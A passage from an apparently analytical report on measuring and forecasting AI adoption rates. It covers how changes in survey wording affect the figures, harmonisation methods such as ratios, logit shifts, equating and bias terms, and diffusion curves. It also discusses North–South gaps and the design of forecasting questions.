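Brazil's question covers the same period but includes any kind of use, though its follow-up question about activities might let researchers pick out content creation. Slovenia's 2024 question also includes any use but has no such follow-up, so its rate would still count slightly too many people. The UK's question covers only the past month, and recoding can't add people who last used a chatbot ten weeks ago.

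Bick and colleagues applied a shared definition, AI use in production alone, to American and European firms and found rates of 7% and 4% respectively. Evidence that many American firms read the question more broadly casts doubt on this comparison, because recoding can't correct for differences in how respondents understood the question. Limiting the comparison to production also discards a lot of data, since most European firms with AI don't use it there.

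Researchers can also standardize the analysis. *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* applied the same statistical program to official firm surveys in 11 countries, and Calvino and colleagues did much the same in 15. This does not remove the differences between the survey questions.

### Split samples

In a split-sample experiment, random halves of one sample answer different versions of a question at the same time, so the difference in rates estimates the effect of the wording. Using that estimate to adjust other data requires assuming that the effect is the same in other countries and years.

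The Census Bureau could run such experiments cheaply. Each round gets about 20,000 responses, so each of two wordings would get about 10,000. If the rates were 10% and 17%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. Even for a group of firms with only 1,000 responses to each wording, the margin would be about three points, small enough to show whether the wording affects large firms more than small ones.

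The most useful test for international comparisons would be to give half the American sample Eurostat's list of eight technologies. That would replace the rough guess of 30% for the US with a measurement, without the need to convert the American rate using a relationship estimated in Europe.

### Joining two series

When a survey changes its question, statisticians can convert the old figures to the new scale using a period when they have both. The US rates of 10% on the old wording and 17% on the new one come from neighboring rounds of the BTOS, which is close enough to an overlap for an example. There are three common ways to convert other old rates:

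- **Ratio:** multiply the old rate by 17/10, or 1.7.
- **Fixed difference:** add 7 percentage points.
- **Logit shift:** convert the rate to its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), add a constant, and convert back.

For the logit shift, the constant is

logit(0.17) − logit(0.10) = −1.59 + 2.20 = 0.61

A rate of 30% in the old series has a logit of −0.85. Adding 0.61 gives −0.24, which converts back to 1/(1 + e^0.24), or 44%. The table also includes 3.7% because the old series began at that rate.

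| Old wording | Ratio | Fixed difference | Logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 6% | 11% | 7% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 30% | 51% | 37% | 44% |

Each rule makes a different assumption about the firms that the old question missed. The ratio assumes that the old question missed seven firms for every ten that said yes. The fixed difference assumes that it always missed 7% of all firms, even in September 2023, when far fewer used AI. The logit shift assumes that the new wording multiplies the odds of a yes answer by about 1.8.

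Adjusting the figures by a ratio implies that the share of US firms using AI grew 2.7-fold between September 2023 and November 2025, while adjusting them by a fixed difference implies 1.6-fold growth.

One overlap point can't show which of the three rules is right, because each rule has one unknown constant, which is set to fit that point exactly. A second overlap at a different rate would test them. The ratio fails at high rates, because it would convert any old rate above 59% to more than 100%. The logit shift always gives a rate between 0% and 100%, but it could still be wrong at 30%.

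Large firms provide a rough second data point. All three rules convert their old rate of about 12% to 19% or 20%, but their rate on the new wording was about 30% a few months later. Growth is unlikely to explain the difference, because the rate for all firms rose by only about one percentage point after the wording changed. Two countries with the same 10% rate on the old wording could therefore have quite different rates on the new one, depending on their mix of firms.

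The Census Bureau may already have better evidence. It divides its sample into six panels and normally surveys each one every 12 weeks, so many firms should have answered the old question in one round and the new one in the next. Their answers would show which kinds of firm switched from no to yes, although some of those firms would have started using AI between the two rounds.

Even a long overlap can mislead, as the US found when it redesigned its unemployment survey in 1994. For a year and a half before the change, the government tested the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month. The unemployment rate in this sample was about half a point higher than in the main survey, which suggested that the new questions would raise the official rate. But government economists later found that the new questions had little effect on the rate, and that much of the gap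 came from differences between the two samples. Randomly splitting one sample between the old and new questionnaires would have avoided this problem.

Statistical offices can also decline to join two series, to avoid giving users a false trend. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, advises against directly comparing its 2025/26 survey with an earlier one on the same topics, because the methods and question design changed.

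### Regression bridges and equating

A regression bridge uses countries that have both measures to predict the missing measure for another country. The prediction is

predicted y = ȳ + r × (s_y / s_x) × (x − x̄)

Here x is the known measure and y the missing one, x̄ and ȳ are their averages, s_x and s_y their standard deviations, and r their correlation. The method assumes that the new country follows the same relationship as the others. If it doesn't, the estimate can be wrong, as when Bick and colleagues projected 34% for American firms, twice the measured 17%.

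A regression bridge also pulls predictions towards the average, so converting a figure and then converting it back doesn't recover the original. Suppose a country's any-purpose rate is ten points above average. If we use a correlation of 0.86 to predict its production rate, and then predict the any-purpose rate from that, we get a figure only 7.4 points above average (10 × 0.86²).

Equating avoids this shrinkage. It comes from educational testing, where it is used to make scores from different versions of a test comparable. *The new normal* (2021), from the German social science institute GESIS, explains the simplest form, linear equating, which corrects for differences in the mean and standard deviation. The formula is the one above without r, so converting a score and then converting it back returns the original score. The method needs data on both questions from the same population, or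 from random groups within it.

In *Harmonizing Single-Question Instruments for Latent Constructs With Equating Using Political Interest*, Singh (2022) tested whether equating could make scores from two questions about interest in politics comparable. It worked well, and the data could come from either two probability samples of German adults or a non-random online sample. Researchers could therefore equate two questions about AI fairly cheaply, without waiting for a statistical office to run both.

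A more flexible form of equating matches percentiles. Suppose researchers ask a random half of a sample how often they use chatbots, and 24% choose "about once a day" or more. They ask the other half on how many days they used one last week, and 24% report at least four. The researchers would then treat "about once a day" or more as equivalent to at least four days a week. This could help explain the threefold gap between Pew's rate of daily chatbot use and Edelman's rate of near-daily AI use.

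Percentile matching can also convert survey answers given in ranges into estimates of exact amounts. In an experiment that asked 3,484 people how many books they owned, it often did better than taking the middle of each range, and otherwise usually did about as well. Bick and colleagues took the middle for most of their ranges of time spent using AI, so percentile matching might improve their estimates of intensity if they had a group of respondents who gave exact times.

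Equating is much less useful for a yes-or-no question. If 10% say yes to the old wording and 17% to the new one, matching percentiles implies that seven of every 90 people or firms that said no to the old wording should count as users, but it can't identify which seven. The group that answered the new question already provides the national rate, and a researcher still has to choose a rule for converting other years.

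According to Singh's slides *Harmonising political interest with equating*, equating also doesn't fix differences in what the questions measure or in how much random error their answers contain. Equating can give a score for using generative AI at work the same average and spread as one for using any AI at home, but the two will still describe different behavior. Linear equating also keeps each source's countries in the same order, so it couldn't settle whether France or the US is ahead.

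### Keeping the differences in the data

Survey data recycling, a method developed by researchers at Ohio State University and the Polish Academy of Sciences, records the differences between surveys as variables. Some describe the question, such as the length of its answer scale, and others describe the quality of the survey, such as how well its documentation explains the sampling. Analysts can control for these variables when they compare countries.

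A simple version for AI adoption might be

measured rate = country effect + a × list + b × online sample + c × months covered + error

where "list" is 1 if the question lists technologies and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that each feature has the same effect in every country. It also needs different kinds of survey within at least some countries. If every American survey had a general question and every European one had a list, the model could not separate the effect of the list from the difference between the continents.

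The UK is a promising case for harmonisation because its official, central bank and business-group surveys of firms use different methods. But a handful of surveys can't support many control variables, particularly while adoption is also growing quickly.

Recording a survey's quality also can't undo all of its bias. According to the Harmonization Newsletter (2020), researchers can't correct for non-response that depends on what they are measuring, as in an online panel that attracts people because they like AI. A control variable for online panels would help only if another survey showed how large the bias was and the bias was similar across countries.

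### Pooling sources with a bias term

A latent-variable model treats the true adoption rate as an unseen quantity that several sources measure imperfectly. Its simplest form is

measured rate = true rate in the country + bias of the source + random error

With several sources for each country, a harmonisation model can estimate how far each source is above or below the others. It can't identify which source has the right level, because adding five percentage points to every true rate and subtracting five from every bias would fit the data equally well. Analysts therefore have to assume either that one source is unbiased or that the biases average to zero.

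The model also assumes that a source's bias is the same in every country. The seven countries in Bick and colleagues' worker survey show what happens when it isn't. Microsoft's AI User Share is on average 3.7 points higher than the survey's rate of AI use at work. If the survey sets the level, the model subtracts 3.7 points from every Microsoft figure. Giving the two sources equal weight then produces these estimates:

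| | Worker survey | Microsoft | Microsoft minus 3.7 points | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 43.0% | 31.3% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| France | 28.0% | 47.8% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

The pooled estimates put the two countries almost level, which neither source supports. A well-built model would attach wide margins of error to both estimates, but a ranking based on the estimates alone would make the model's failure look like a compromise between the sources. A model with a separate bias term for each source in each country would fit the figures perfectly but could not estimate the true rates.

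Pooling makes more sense for sources whose gaps are fairly steady across countries. But even the worker survey and EU-ICT-HH, which are within four points of each other for France, differ by 12.5 points for Italy, so a common bias term would not work well for both.

### Why methods for attitude scales don't fit

Researchers who study attitudes have a formal test of whether a questionnaire works the same way in different countries. A questionnaire that passes has measurement invariance. The test treats a person's answer to each question j as

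answer to question j = τⱼ + λⱼ × attitude + error

Here λ (lambda) is how strongly the answer depends on the attitude, and τ (tau) is the answer expected from someone whose attitude score is zero. If the λ values are the same across countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other variables, such as age. To compare countries' average attitudes, they normally need equal τ values as well.

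This test needs several questions about the same attitude. If Italians give unusually low answers to one question about trust but not to the others, the problem is probably that question. The test can't be used when a survey has only one question about AI use. When 43% of Americans and 28% of French workers say they use AI, the Americans may use it more, or they may count more things as AI use.

Eurostat's list of eight technologies doesn't solve this, because the items measure use of different technologies rather than one underlying attitude. A factory with self-driving forklifts, for example, has no particular reason to use text mining as well. Invariance tests could identify countries with an unusual mix of technologies, but they wouldn't show whether the mix was real or came from how the questions were translated.

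With anchoring vignettes, respondents rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale they use for themselves, which shows how they use the scale. In one comparison, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. But the Chinese respondents also gave the invented people higher ratings, and correcting for this reversed the order.

The method assumes that people judge the invented characters by the same standards they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands each description the same way. It suits scales with vague answers, such as "a lot of say". It could also help with questions about whether people use AI "frequently", since some may take that to mean daily and others weekly.

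Vignettes are less useful for questions of fact, such as whether someone used a chatbot in the last three months. A survey could describe a woman who reads the AI summary above her search results and ask whether she uses AI. If 70% of Swedes and 40% of Italians said yes, that would show that they understand the term differently. But it wouldn't show how many Swedes or Italians read such summaries, and it would be simpler to ask them directly. Vignettes would be more useful for testing a questionnaire before the main survey.

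### Uses that nobody asked about

None of these methods can recover a kind of use that no survey asked about. Some uses are also hard to ask about. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out that workers may not know their specialized software contains AI.

But researchers can still give bounds, which are the lowest and highest rates consistent with the data and some stated assumptions. For American firms in September 2023, the old wording of the survey question gave an AI use rate of 3.7%. The new wording would have given at least 3.7% if every firm that said yes to the old wording would also have said yes to the new one. It would have given at most 17.3%, the rate measured with the new wording in November 2025, if AI use didn't fall between those dates. These bounds ignore sampling error. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on choosing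 between a ratio, a fixed difference and a logit shift.

Bounds can include unnoticed use as well. If c is the share of people who knowingly use AI and h is the share of everyone else who use it without realizing, then

total use = c + (1 − c) × h

Bick and colleagues found that 43% of American workers and 25.6% of Italian workers knowingly use generative AI for their jobs. Without data on how many others use it unknowingly, we can only say that total use is between 43% and 100% in the US and between 25.6% and 100% in Italy, so Italy's rate could be higher.

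Researchers could narrow these ranges by examining the software used by a random sample of workers who say they don't use AI. Suppose they found that between 20% and 35% of these workers in each country were using it without knowing. Total use would then be between 54% and 63% in the US and between 40% and 52% in Italy, so the US would be ahead even if the share were 20% there and 35% in Italy.

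## How do measurement errors distort forecasts of AI adoption?

A forecast of AI adoption usually extends a curve fitted to past rates. Small errors in those rates can become large errors in the forecast a few years ahead, and a new survey question can raise the measured rate as much as a year or more of real growth would.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The most common choice is the logistic curve:

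p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. Growth in percentage points is fastest at t₀. With a ceiling of 100%, adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90%, or almost eight years if r is 0.56.

Zvi Griliches made the curve standard in economics with a 1957 study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn. For each area he tried values of K until ln(p/(K − p)), plotted against time, came close to a straight line. In Iowa nearly all farmers had already switched, so he could see where the curve levelled off.

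The marketing scholar Frank Bass offered a reason for the S-shape in 1969. In his model some people adopt independently and others copy existing users. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F)

where a is the strength of outside influences such as advertising, b is the strength of imitation, and the adoption rate is K × F. If a is zero, this is the logistic curve with r = b. Bass fitted the model to sales of 11 consumer goods, including refrigerators and televisions. A household's first refrigerator is a one-time event, though, while someone who used a chatbot in spring can be a non-user by autumn. Neither curve allows adoption to fall.

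*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. In earlier work with Rovito on about 115 technologies, Comin and Hobijn found that growth no longer looks logistic once the data include how intensively people use a technology. A logistic curve is therefore a more natural choice for the share of workers who use AI than for the share of working hours they spend using it.

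### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

While adoption is far below its ceiling, the logistic curve is almost exponential:

p(t) ≈ K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt)

Early data can determine the growth rate r and the product K exp(−rt₀), but many combinations of the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ give the same product. Early figures are therefore nearly the same whether adoption levels off soon at a low ceiling or later at a high one.

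The old BTOS question, which asked about AI used in producing goods or services, provides a short series for testing this. The rate was 3.7% in September 2023. Allen reports growth of 68%, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024 and 9.6% in September 2025. The table shows straight-line fits to ln(p/(K − p)) for two very different values of the ceiling K.

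| September | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 3.7% | 5.7% | 9.6% | | | |
| Ceiling of 20% (r = 0.70) | 3.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 12.8% | 18% | 19% |
| Ceiling of 80% (r = 0.52) | 3.6% | 5.9% | 9.4% | 14.7% | 31% | 51% |

In the years with data, the two curves are never more than 0.2 percentage points apart, which is less than the sampling error of a single survey, but by 2030 they differ by 32 points. More data from the same period would hardly help to choose between them. For example, the Economic Innovation Group gives 4.6% for the start of 2024, when both curves give 4.3%. Bonney and colleagues give 5.4% for that February, and both curves are almost a point lower.

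Estimating K from the data doesn't solve the problem. The rate grew by about 55% in the first year and 68% in the second, but percentage growth on a logistic curve always slows. The best fit would therefore have no ceiling, which can't be right for a share of firms. The error can also go the other way. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that Bass models fitted to short series often put the ceiling close to the last observation, and that the estimated speed falls as the estimated ceiling rises. The table shows the same trade-off, with r at 0.70 for the low ceiling and 0.52 for the high one.

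With so little evidence, people have read the old series in contradictory ways. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though he picked the date from the data and calls the result exploratory. Allen reports a slowdown in the second quarter of 2025. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with sharp falls at the largest firms, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy".

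The employment-weighted rate depends heavily on a small number of large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 2.2% of BTOS responses, or about 440 in a round of 20,000. At an adoption rate of 12%, the margin of error for these firms in one round is about three points. Because they account for 56% of employment, their sampling error alone could move the employment-weighted rate by 1.7 points. Averaging several rounds would reduce this error, but a one-point fall is still weak evidence that adoption has peaked.

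The two curves would have been about two points apart by September 2026, enough to start distinguishing them with the survey, but the Census Bureau replaced the question in November 2025.

Countries with very high adoption should be more useful for estimating the ceiling. In Microsoft's data, Singapore's rate rose by about 0.6 points a month in early 2026 and then by 0.3 points a month, reaching 64.3%. Adoption there may be levelling off, or a revision to one of Microsoft's scaling factors may have slowed the measured growth. Another year of data would help a lot in distinguishing between these explanations.

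### Three errors on the curve

If true adoption follows a logistic curve and a survey always counts the same fraction of users, measured adoption also follows a logistic curve, with the same growth rate r and midpoint t₀ but a proportionally lower ceiling. The error doesn't distort the estimated growth rate as long as the forecaster lowers the ceiling too. For example, suppose true adoption in the invented country of Korland has a ceiling of 100% and r = 0.5, but the survey counts only half the users. Measured adoption then has a ceiling of 50% and the same r.

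| Korland | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 40% | 93% |
| Survey | 10% | 20% | 47% |
| Forecast from the survey, with a 100% ceiling | | | 75% |

The forecast of 75% is wrong about both true adoption and the survey's result. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 50% would have predicted the survey's result exactly. The ceiling matters for any narrow question. For example, the ceiling for AI in production is the share of firms that will ever use it for that purpose, which could be far below 100%.

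Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes the official rate as stuck between 3% and 9% for two and a half years, but a rise from 3% to 9% is a tripling. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, finds that 46.6% of businesses use AI, based on what they spend, and it may be right that the official level was too low.

If a series break shifts the adoption rate by δ on the logit scale, a forecaster who doesn't notice it will mistake the shift for δ/r extra years of diffusion, where r is the annual growth rate on that scale. The effect on the estimated speed depends on how many years the data cover. A shift of 0.6 adds 0.6 a year to the slope between two points one year apart, but only 0.06 a year if they are ten years apart.

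Slow drift in what people call AI is harder to spot because it doesn't happen on a particular date. Suppose the share of Korlanders who use AI stays at 40%, but the share of those users who realize they use it rises from 50% to 80% over four years. The survey rate will rise from 20% to 32%. Extending that growth on the logit scale for another four years gives 47%, although the survey rate can't exceed 40%. Drift can also lower the measured rate, if people stop thinking of a familiar feature as AI. A forecaster could look for drift by asking the same people each year about specific activities as well as about "AI". If the rate for "AI" grows much faster than the rate for the activities, some of its growth probably comes from a change in vocabulary.

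The technology being measured can also change. A curve fitted in 2023 to the flat rates that Bick and colleagues report for European firms would have predicted almost no growth, but by 2025 the rate had more than doubled. One plausible explanation is that the figures combine two curves, an old one for machine learning and similar tools and a new one for generative AI. Griliches didn't have this problem because hybrid corn remained recognizably the same kind of product while he studied it.

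### How much growth the American break imitates

On the logit scale, the old BTOS rate rose by 0.56 in the year to September 2025. The wider question then added about 0.61, so the time-equivalent of the break is

0.61 / 0.56 ≈ 1.1 years

or about 13 months of diffusion. This depends on the scale. The jump was seven percentage points and the previous year's growth was 3.9, so someone extending a straight line would see almost two years of growth.

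The effect of the new wording also varies by industry. Allen reports that it raised the measured adoption rate by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. These figures imply logit shifts of about 0.53 and 1.03. At the national pace of 0.56 a year, those shifts equal about 11 months of growth in professional services and 22 in manufacturing. A forecaster who ignored the wording change would wrongly conclude that manufacturing was suddenly catching up.

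The new series now has enough data to test two forecasting methods, both of which assume a ceiling of 100%. One fits a single curve through the 5.7% of September 2024 and the 17.3% of November 2025. The other starts from the 17.3% but takes the growth rate from the old series alone.

| | Speed (r) | Early October 2026 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the break | 1.06 | 35% | 84% |
| Allows for the break | 0.56 | 26% | 53% |
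| Survey | | 24.6% | |

The forecast that allowed for the change in wording came within about a point of the result, while the one that ignored it missed by ten points. This is only one test, over 11 months, and both forecasts for 2028 still depend on a guess about the ceiling on adoption. But allowing for the change requires only its date. Poleg's *Firms using AI* takes a similar precaution by plotting the two wordings as separate series and warning readers not to treat the jump as growth.

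A forecaster can also estimate the speed and the break together:

logit(rate) = α + rt + δ × new + error

where "new" is 1 for surveys with the new wording and 0 for earlier ones. Both series then help to estimate r. The method assumes that the two rates grow at the same speed on the logit scale, which may fail if marketing uses are spreading faster than production uses. The Bureau's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 would need another such term, with only a few surveys so far to estimate it from.

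### Is the gap between rich and poor countries widening?

Microsoft says the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South "continues to widen" and adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North. The latest figures below come from IT之家, and the last two rows are calculated from the rates.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
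|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Gap in logits | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The gap between adoption rates in the North and South grew by 29% in percentage points, but the ratio between them rose by less than 2%. The claim that adoption grew "more than twice as fast" in the North is also true only in percentage points. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the North gained 2.8 points and the South 1.3, or 11% and 9% growth respectively. In the following quarter, the South grew slightly faster in percentage terms, by 5.2% against 4.7%.

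The gap in percentage points would widen somewhat even if the South were following the same curve a few years later. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, yearly growth is about r × p(1 − p), where p is the adoption rate and r sets the speed of growth. If r is the same in both regions, the leader gains more points as long as the two adoption rates add up to less than 100%, and they currently add up to 45%.

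A shared curve would produce 1.6 of the 2.8 points by which the gap between North and South widened from early 2025 to mid-2026. The South gained 0.25 on the logit scale over that period. If the North had gained the same amount, its rate would have reached 27.6% and the gap 11.4 points. The other 1.2 points of widening come from faster growth in the North. At its own recent pace, the South was about 3.1 years behind at the start of the period and 3.3 years behind at the end.

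A forecaster has to choose one of these scales, and that choice affects the forecast more than the recent change in the gap does. The forecasts here extend each region's growth since early 2025.

| What stays constant | Gap in mid-2031 | Gap in mid-2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year | 25 points | 37 points |
| Percentage growth per year | 38 points | Impossible (the North passes 100% in 2032) |
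| Logits gained per year, ceiling of 100% | 25 points | 23 points |

In the logit forecast, the gap shrinks in the 2030s because the North runs out of people who don't use AI. This assumes that both regions have the same maximum adoption rate. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. If those were the maximums, the gap would eventually settle at about 24 points, although internet access will presumably keep growing.

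Both views have some historical support. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries' lag behind rich ones in adopting new technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how widely the two groups used those technologies after adopting them had grown.

The size of the gap between North and South is less certain than its change. Microsoft's world rate implies that the North has about a fifth of the working-age population, so China is almost certainly in the South, where it would make up about a quarter of the people. If China's rate in early 2025 was 42%, as its official count suggests, instead of Microsoft's 15.4%, the South's rate would have been about 19% and the gap 3.5 points instead of 9.8. Even if the official count is too high, correcting China's rate alone could change the gap by more than all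 the widening reported so far.

The North is gaining more users per 100 people, but the two regions' proportional growth is almost the same. A planner estimating how many people will lack AI tools in 2030 should use percentage points. Ratios or logits are better for judging whether the South is following the same path as the North.

### What firms expect to do

Firms in the BTOS also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives a forecast that doesn't depend on any curve. Comparing these expectations with later rates of AI use gives a short track record. The figures for expected use come from Bonney and colleagues, Allen and the U.S. Census Bureau.

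| Expectation | Rate at the time | Expected rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, for early fall 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% |
| Start of 2025, for mid-2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% |
| End of 2025, for the first half of 2026 | 18% | Over 20% | Up to 20% by early May |
| December 2025 to May 2026, for the following six months | 17% to 20% | 20% to 23% | 24.6% in early October |

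Firms expected too much AI adoption in 2024, were about right in 2025 and perhaps expected too little in 2026. Assuming no change would have been more accurate in the first case and clearly less accurate in the second and last. Firms' expectations therefore seem to contain some information, but four overlapping comparisons are far too few to correct for a consistent bias.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Research Spotlight* describes a paper that also found that businesses' expectations about using AI did not always come true. Businesses may be getting better at predicting their use, but the paper calls for a longer data series to confirm this and recommends caution in using expectations for economic forecasts.

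The total can also be correct when many firms' individual answers are wrong. If 9% of firms plan to use AI and 9% later do, half of the firms that planned to use it may have dropped their plans, while an equal number of other firms adopted it without having planned to. The Census Bureau could check this by comparing each firm's plan with what the firm reports 24 weeks later.

The change in wording also left some predictions with no comparable outcome to check them against. Firms' predictions from October 2025 would look much too cautious next to the adoption rate the following spring, because the firms had answered a narrower question than the one used to measure that rate.

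### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Forecasting questions need a rule for deciding the right answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of 339 experts. One question asks what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist, according to a future study by the St. Louis Fed or a similar one. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 18% and the median member of the public predicted 10%.

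The baseline changed after the experts had answered. The question gave them a figure of 2.0% for late 2024, from an early version of a study. A newer version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. The question was already inconsistent, because it also quoted a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of 3.35%, not 2.0%.

We don't know what the experts would have forecast for 2030 if they had seen 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by estimating how much of a working day AI could assist might have kept that answer. One who expected ninefold growth would have said 37%. Adding the same logit gain to the new baseline gives 31%. The revision therefore leaves almost 20 points of uncertainty about how to interpret the 2030 forecast.

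The revised baseline also affects how accurate the experts' forecasts seem. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the same question, lists the panel's forecasts as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Bick and colleagues estimated 5.2% in early 2026. If that figure is comparable with the revised baseline, the experts underestimated the level of use but overestimated its growth, expecting it to double from 2% when it grew by about a quarter from 4.1%.

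The market sorts outcomes into ranges, the lowest of which is under 5%. The 5.2% estimate is just above that cutoff, so converting respondents' answers into minutes differently could move it into another range.

The panel's rules for resolving the question are unusually thorough, but they don't specify whether time worked by AI agents counts as assisted time. If there is no new St. Louis Fed study, the institute will choose a similar one based on its national coverage and whether it surveys people about work hours. The institute will take the average of any published range, and if it finds no acceptable study, it will use the panel's own estimate of current use. But a new edition of the St. Louis Fed study takes priority even if its survey question has changed. If the 2030 edition measured how long AI agents worked on a person's behalf, an employee with three agents running all day could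 report 24 hours of AI work in an eight-hour day.

Another question on the panel asks what share of US adults will report using AI for companionship at least once a day. The baseline is 6%, from a 2025 poll that let respondents decide what companionship meant, and the median forecast for 2030 is 15%. However, the question's rules also accept polls about "emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". If this longer list raised the rate by three quarters, as a list of technologies did in the BTOS, the baseline would be 10.5%, and half of the predicted growth would come from the change in wording.

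If no suitable poll exists for this question, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself and copy the earlier wording as closely as possible. But it would recruit them through an online platform, so the sample could still differ from the baseline sample. Forecasters can also misread a question's wording. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI tutoring from their analysis because so many forecasters had misunderstood it.

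Public forecasting platforms face the same difficulties. Metaculus' *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be* lists factors that forecasters consider important, including Gallup's upward trend, S-curve growth, errors in self-reported use and the possibility that daily use will level off fairly low because many jobs can't rely on AI. Another is the history of personal computers, which suggests 30% by 2030. Gallup's daily rate doubled from 8% in mid-2025 to 16% in the third quarter of 2026. If growth continued at that pace toward a ceiling of 100%, the rate would pass 30% around the end of 2027, so the computer comparison implies a much lower ceiling or a sharp slowdown.

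The choice of survey also matters. In November 2025, the survey behind Allen's worker figures found that 12% of American workers had used generative AI daily in the previous week. Gallup might also split "daily" into "once a day" and "several times a day", as it did in its World Poll. A forecasting question about the share answering "daily" would then need a rule for adding the two answers.

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption* asks how far ahead of Anthropic OpenAI will be among US businesses in Ramp's index for April 2026. It gives April 2025 as an example of the calculation (32.01% − 7.94% = 24.07 points). The question uses the figures "as first reported", so later revisions can't change the result. But if Ramp changed its method before publishing the April 2026 figures, the first report would already include the change.

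### Writing questions that survive a new survey

The BTOS shows that a change in survey wording can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Suppose that in September 2025, when the survey's AI adoption rate was about 10%, a platform had asked whether the BTOS would show at least 15% of firms using AI by the end of the year. At the existing pace of growth, the rate would have reached 15% around July 2026, so a well-informed forecaster would have said no. With the new wording, the BTOS reported 17.3% in November, and the question would have resolved as yes.

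Question writers can prevent most of this in advance:

- Copy the survey's exact question into the forecasting question, along with its population, reference period and weights. Specify what happens to "do not know" answers.
- Decide what a change of wording will do. For a question that closes within a few months, the last figure under the old wording may be close enough. For a longer one, name a method for converting the new figure, or pay for a small survey with the old wording.
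- Avoid simply cancelling the question if the survey changes. The BTOS changed its AI question twice in 12 months, so this rule would probably cancel most questions that run for several years.
- Calculate the baseline with the same method that will produce the answer. If the rule takes the midpoint of a range, show forecasters the midpoint from the latest version of the study.
- Say whether the answer is the first published figure or the latest revision, and on what date someone will look it up.
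- For gaps between countries, specify points or a ratio. On Microsoft's figures, "Will the gap widen?" could get a yes in points and a no in ratio for the same quarter, as it did in the second quarter of 2026.

It also helps to ask separately whether the survey will change its question. In September 2025, a forecaster might have seen an even chance of a change within a year. If adoption kept growing at its previous rate, measured adoption would be about 16% under the old wording and 26% under a broader one. The forecast should then have a peak near each figure, because a single estimate of 21% would be a poor prediction under either wording. If a forecasting platform collects a forecast for each wording, it can score people on how well they predicted AI adoption without also scoring their guesses about the Census Bureau's wording.

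## What happens when productivity forecasts and policy targets rest on adoption rates?

Economists often forecast AI's effect on productivity by multiplying an adoption rate by other quantities. If the rate is a third too high and the other quantities are right, the forecast is also a third too high. Governments also set targets for adoption rates and use the rates to compare themselves with rivals.

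### From users to output

The basic calculation has three factors:

time saved across the workforce = share of workers using AI × share of their hours spent using it × time saved per hour of use

Bick and colleagues measured the last two factors together. They asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. American users' answers averaged 6.1% of their working hours, and 37.1% of American workers had used AI that week. The time saved across the whole American workforce was therefore

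0.371 × 6.1% ≈ 2.3%

The six European countries ranged from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the UK.

The adoption rate and the time savings have to cover the same people. The better-known American adoption rate of 43% comes from the 2026 survey alone and includes people who use AI for their job but hadn't done so that week. Multiplying it by 6.1% would give 2.6%, which wrongly counts time savings for those people.

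Across the seven countries, each hour of AI use saved about 0.6 hours of other work. Bick and colleagues consider this broadly in line with experiments, in which productivity gains ranged from 5% for taxi drivers to 96% for radiologists. But the average gain in the eight experiments was 31%, about half as much. Workers may overestimate what AI saves them, or the experiments may understate the gain per hour of use because participants didn't use AI the whole time. If each hour of use saved only 0.31 hours, the American figure would fall from 2.3% to about 1.2%.

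Average savings among AI users differ little between countries (4.8% to 6.1% of working hours), so differences in time savings across all workers come mostly from adoption rates. Microsoft's AI User Share for early 2026 is about a quarter lower than the worker survey's adoption rate for the US and 70% higher for France. If a forecaster used it in place of the survey's rates, estimated time savings across all workers would be 1.7% in both countries, and the US lead over France would disappear.

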